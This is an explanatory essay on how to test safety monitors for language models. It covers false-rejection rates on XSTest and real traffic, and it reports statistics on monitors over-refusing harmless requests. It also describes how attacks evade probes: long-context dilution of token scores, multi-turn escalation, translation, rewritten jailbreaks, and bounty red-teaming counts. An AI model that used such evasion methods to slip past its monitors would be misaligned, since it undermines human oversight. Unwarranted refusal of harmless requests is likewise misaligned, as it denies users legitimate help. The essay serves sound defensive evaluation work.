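Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds by aiming for a rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The measured rates on production traffic were lower, between 0.036% and 0.073%. Tehabsim and colleagues, by contrast, found rates far above the target when they moved from a curated collection to requests from real users. Engineers therefore need to measure the rate on their own traffic, whichever public collection they use for tuning.

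An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate of false rejections for one group of users. Sharma and colleagues report that their monitor, built to block requests about chemical weapons, raised false rejections more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Chemists could therefore find such a monitor a nuisance even though most people would never notice it. As with night images, test builders need a separate test set for each group of legitimate users whose requests come close to the forbidden topic.

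### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A person who asks how to "kill" a frozen computer program should get an answer. XSTest, a public test set from 2024, checks whether safe requests like this are wrongly rejected. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes it as having 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench, a larger collection, also includes 600 harmful prompts. The harmful prompts expose a monitor that accepts everything.

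*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that ordinary requests cannot replace safe requests that look unsafe in a test set. Two defences refused, on average, fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, which includes safe requests that look unsafe, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

Some recent monitors do much better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false rejection rate of 4.8% on XSTest, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0%. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so these rates correspond to 12 and 10 false rejections. The second paper presents its lower rate as an improvement, but a difference of two prompts could easily be due to chance.

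*Chasing Moving Targets* notes that XSTest may also be getting too easy. Kramár and colleagues asked security experts to write and label harder questions for their field. These include requests to explain a famous data breach or check code for weaknesses. In the table, every monitor rejected far more of these questions than of ordinary prompts.

However, the rates for these questions are imprecise. The paper's list of set sizes omits the harmless security questions, but nearly all the reported rates fit a set of 149 single prompts and 61 conversations. If so, the sliding-window probe's 6.7% would be 10 mistakes in 149, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 12%.

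### New kinds of harm

An image classifier is wrong about every object outside its list of classes, so the monitor should reject all such objects. A prompt to a language model can be harmless even when its topic is new, so a novelty set for a language-model monitor needs both harmful and harmless requests about each new topic.

The policy also determines what belongs in the test set. If the policy covers only chemical weapons, accepting a request for malware is not an error. The set should contain harms that the policy forbids but the monitor's training data did not include, such as those involving a newly restricted substance.

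Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, proposed separate tests for well-known failures, for kinds of failure new to the monitors, and for future systems such as agents. The first new test they published was of the third kind. Later work from the same project compares monitors on many categories of harm without withholding any. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general-purpose language models with a very simple instruction did better than five commercial monitors. A year later, Waibl and colleagues tested 33 monitors and found no significant difference between the leading specialised monitors and the leading general-purpose models on plainly harmful prompts. The best specialised monitor caught 94.9% and a leading general-purpose model caught 93.5%.

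These results do not show how well the monitors handle new harms. The 33 monitors come from 17 developers, and outsiders rarely know which categories were in their training data, so only someone who trains a monitor can be sure a category was left out.

Leaving a category out of training is easier here than with images. Withholding an image class means training a different $f$, but the builder of a probe can leave out a category of harm without changing the language model, and the probe is small enough to retrain for each category. The language model's training data will usually have covered the withheld topic, so the test is still easier than one on a harm that nobody had written about. With 100 harmful prompts per category, as in the set by Waibl and colleagues, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Tests that withhold a category from a probe still seem to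 be rare.

### Longer texts, more turns and other languages

Kramár and colleagues made very long prompts by combining short requests with large amounts of code from public sources. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The linear and attention probes, trained only on short prompts, missed nearly all the attacks in the long ones.

An average explains why. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and the 899,900 tokens of harmless code each score −1. The average is

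$$\frac{100 \times 10 - 899{,}900 \times 1}{900{,}000} \approx -0.999,$$

almost the same as for code alone. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but creates another problem. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score by accident, the chance that at least one of 900,000 has one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{900{,}000} \approx 59\%.$$

One probe that relied on the highest scores caught every attack in the long prompts but rejected 82% of the harmless long ones. The sliding-window probe, a compromise between the two approaches, missed 3% of the attacks and rejected 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Test builders need both harmful and harmless long prompts to see this difference.

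The attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small general-purpose model, missed 55%. A single weighted score would have hidden this failure, because the probe's overall error was 3.53%, slightly lower than the small model's 3.71%.

The long prompts also show how easily altered copies of training data leak into a test. The team made 2,147 harmful long prompts, but 1,711 of them came from requests that were also in the training data. The team removed those, leaving 436. As with altered photographs, splitting the original requests between training and test sets before lengthening them would have prevented the overlap.

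For conversations, test designers must also decide what counts as one example. A conversation may begin innocently and turn harmful in the tenth message, so a single label for the whole exchange does not show when the monitor should step in. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the monitor flags it at any point during the reply. They note that this may underestimate the attacks' success, since harmful text may already have appeared. False rejections also accumulate over a conversation. If a monitor wrongly rejects 0.1% of harmless messages, independently of each other, about 5% of harmless 50-message conversations will contain at least one false rejection. Evaluators should therefore state whether a rate applies to messages or to whole conversations.

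The weakness on conversations may come partly from a shortage of training data. The sliding-window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, three times its miss rate on single prompts, but only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks.

A change of language is harder to categorize. Waibl and colleagues treat translation into less common languages as an attack technique, because language models are less capable in them. But millions of people speak and write these languages with no intention of fooling anyone, and for their requests the change is an ordinary shift. Test builders can put the translated prompts in either set, provided that they include harmless prompts in the same languages. They also need to check that the translations preserve the prompts' meaning. In Waibl and colleagues' work, 74 translations still failed the quality check after five attempts.

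### Did the tool-use probe really transfer?

Tatsat and Shater tested a bigger change by moving their probes to another benchmark without new training or tuning. The results look surprisingly good.

| Monitored model | Held-out steps from the original dataset | Steps from the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% correct | 87.7% correct |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% correct | 77.7% correct |

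But the two columns have different mixes of steps. In the original test for GPT-OSS, 52% of the steps needed a tool, so a probe that always predicted "tool needed" would have been right 52% of the time. For the new benchmark, the share follows from how often the agents themselves were right. If a share $s$ of the steps needs a tool, an agent that misses a share $a$ of the necessary calls and makes unnecessary calls on a share $b$ of the other steps is right on

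$$1 - \big(s\,a + (1-s)\,b\big)$$

of all steps. The agent built on GPT-OSS was right 83.6% of the time, with $a = 10.8\%$ and $b = 56.3\%$. This gives $s \approx 88\%$. The figures for Gemma, which are very different, give the same share.

A probe that always predicted "tool needed" would therefore be right on about 88% of the steps. The GPT-OSS probe did no better than that, and the Gemma probe did worse. The probes may still have had some predictive value on the new benchmark, but overall accuracy cannot show whether they did. Reporting their recall and false alarm rate separately would have shown this. Tatsat and Shater conclude that the thresholds need adjusting for a new set of tools.

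### Prompts written to get past the monitor

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to make a language model give help it would normally refuse. To test monitors against jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues applied 13 known techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, which produced 6,406 prompts. They labeled harmless requests as harmless even when written in the style of an attack.

The median false rejection rate on harmless prompts written in the style of an attack was 50.4% for specialised monitors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. One commercial monitor caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts on average over four jailbreak sets but also rejected 81.9% of the harmless ones. It evidently responds much more to the style of a prompt than to what the person is asking for. If the test had contained only attacks, this monitor would have looked like the best one.

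Whether this counts as a failure depends on the policy, as it did with adversarial images that did not fool $f$. An operator may decide to reject anything that looks like tampering. The two labels then support different tests, and evaluators should report which one they use.

A test set can contain thousands of prompts but only a few distinct requests. Waibl and colleagues also used a tool that combines attack techniques in hundreds of ways to make 9,069 prompts from 11 requests. Only one of those requests was harmless, so the false rejection rate on this set is based on variations of a single sentence. Sharma and colleagues tested 5,681 attacks that used techniques missing from the monitor's training data, but the attacks covered only ten forbidden questions. The monitored system blocked more than 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. If the correlation between attacks on the same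 question were just 0.1, the 5,681 attacks would be equivalent to about 98 independent ones under the earlier formula for grouped images. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but a difference of a few points between two monitors could be.

Cunningham and colleagues split their data by author, much as Dario and colleagues split their images by runway. They tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts were not in the training data. They were less strict when combining a probe with another classifier, because they chose the weights on the test set. Equal weights did nearly as well, so choosing them this way probably had little effect on the results.

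Attack prompts also need their own labels, because rewriting a harmful request can make it harmless. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests, then ran each rewritten version and used an automatic grader to check that the reply was harmful. The sliding-window probe missed 42% of these prompts but only 9% of the original requests. The researchers also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. A fixed test set cannot measure how often such attackers succeed.

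For that purpose, companies pay people to attack the complete system. Participants found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts instead of 0.019, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally easy to attack, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. Attempts by the same person are also related, which makes the comparison less certain.

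### Test prompts that the monitor has already seen

Text in a test set is more likely than photographs to leak into training data. Many text classifiers start from a language model trained on large amounts of web text, which may include prompts from public test sets such as XSTest, perhaps with their labels. A monitor could then recognise a prompt about "killing" a process without having learned to handle similar ones.

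Test builders can check for this by writing new prompts that follow the same pattern. If a monitor wrongly rejects 4% of 250 public prompts and 10% of 250 new ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the new prompts might be harder, so someone who does not know which set each prompt comes from should compare their difficulty. Builders can then keep part of the new set private to test later monitors. Waibl and colleagues release their sets only to people who request access, which slows the leak but does not prevent it.

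A monitor can also have an advantage on prompts it has never seen. Waibl and colleagues used a Mistral language model to write some of their harmful prompts. In the first run, another Mistral model detected about 97% of all the harmful prompts, well ahead of every other monitor. The team suspected that it was picking up on the related model's writing style, so they had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 machine-written prompts. The Mistral monitor's score fell to 94%, while no other monitor's score changed much. Test builders who use a language model to write prompts should therefore choose one unrelated to the monitors they will test, and compare the results with those on prompts written by people.
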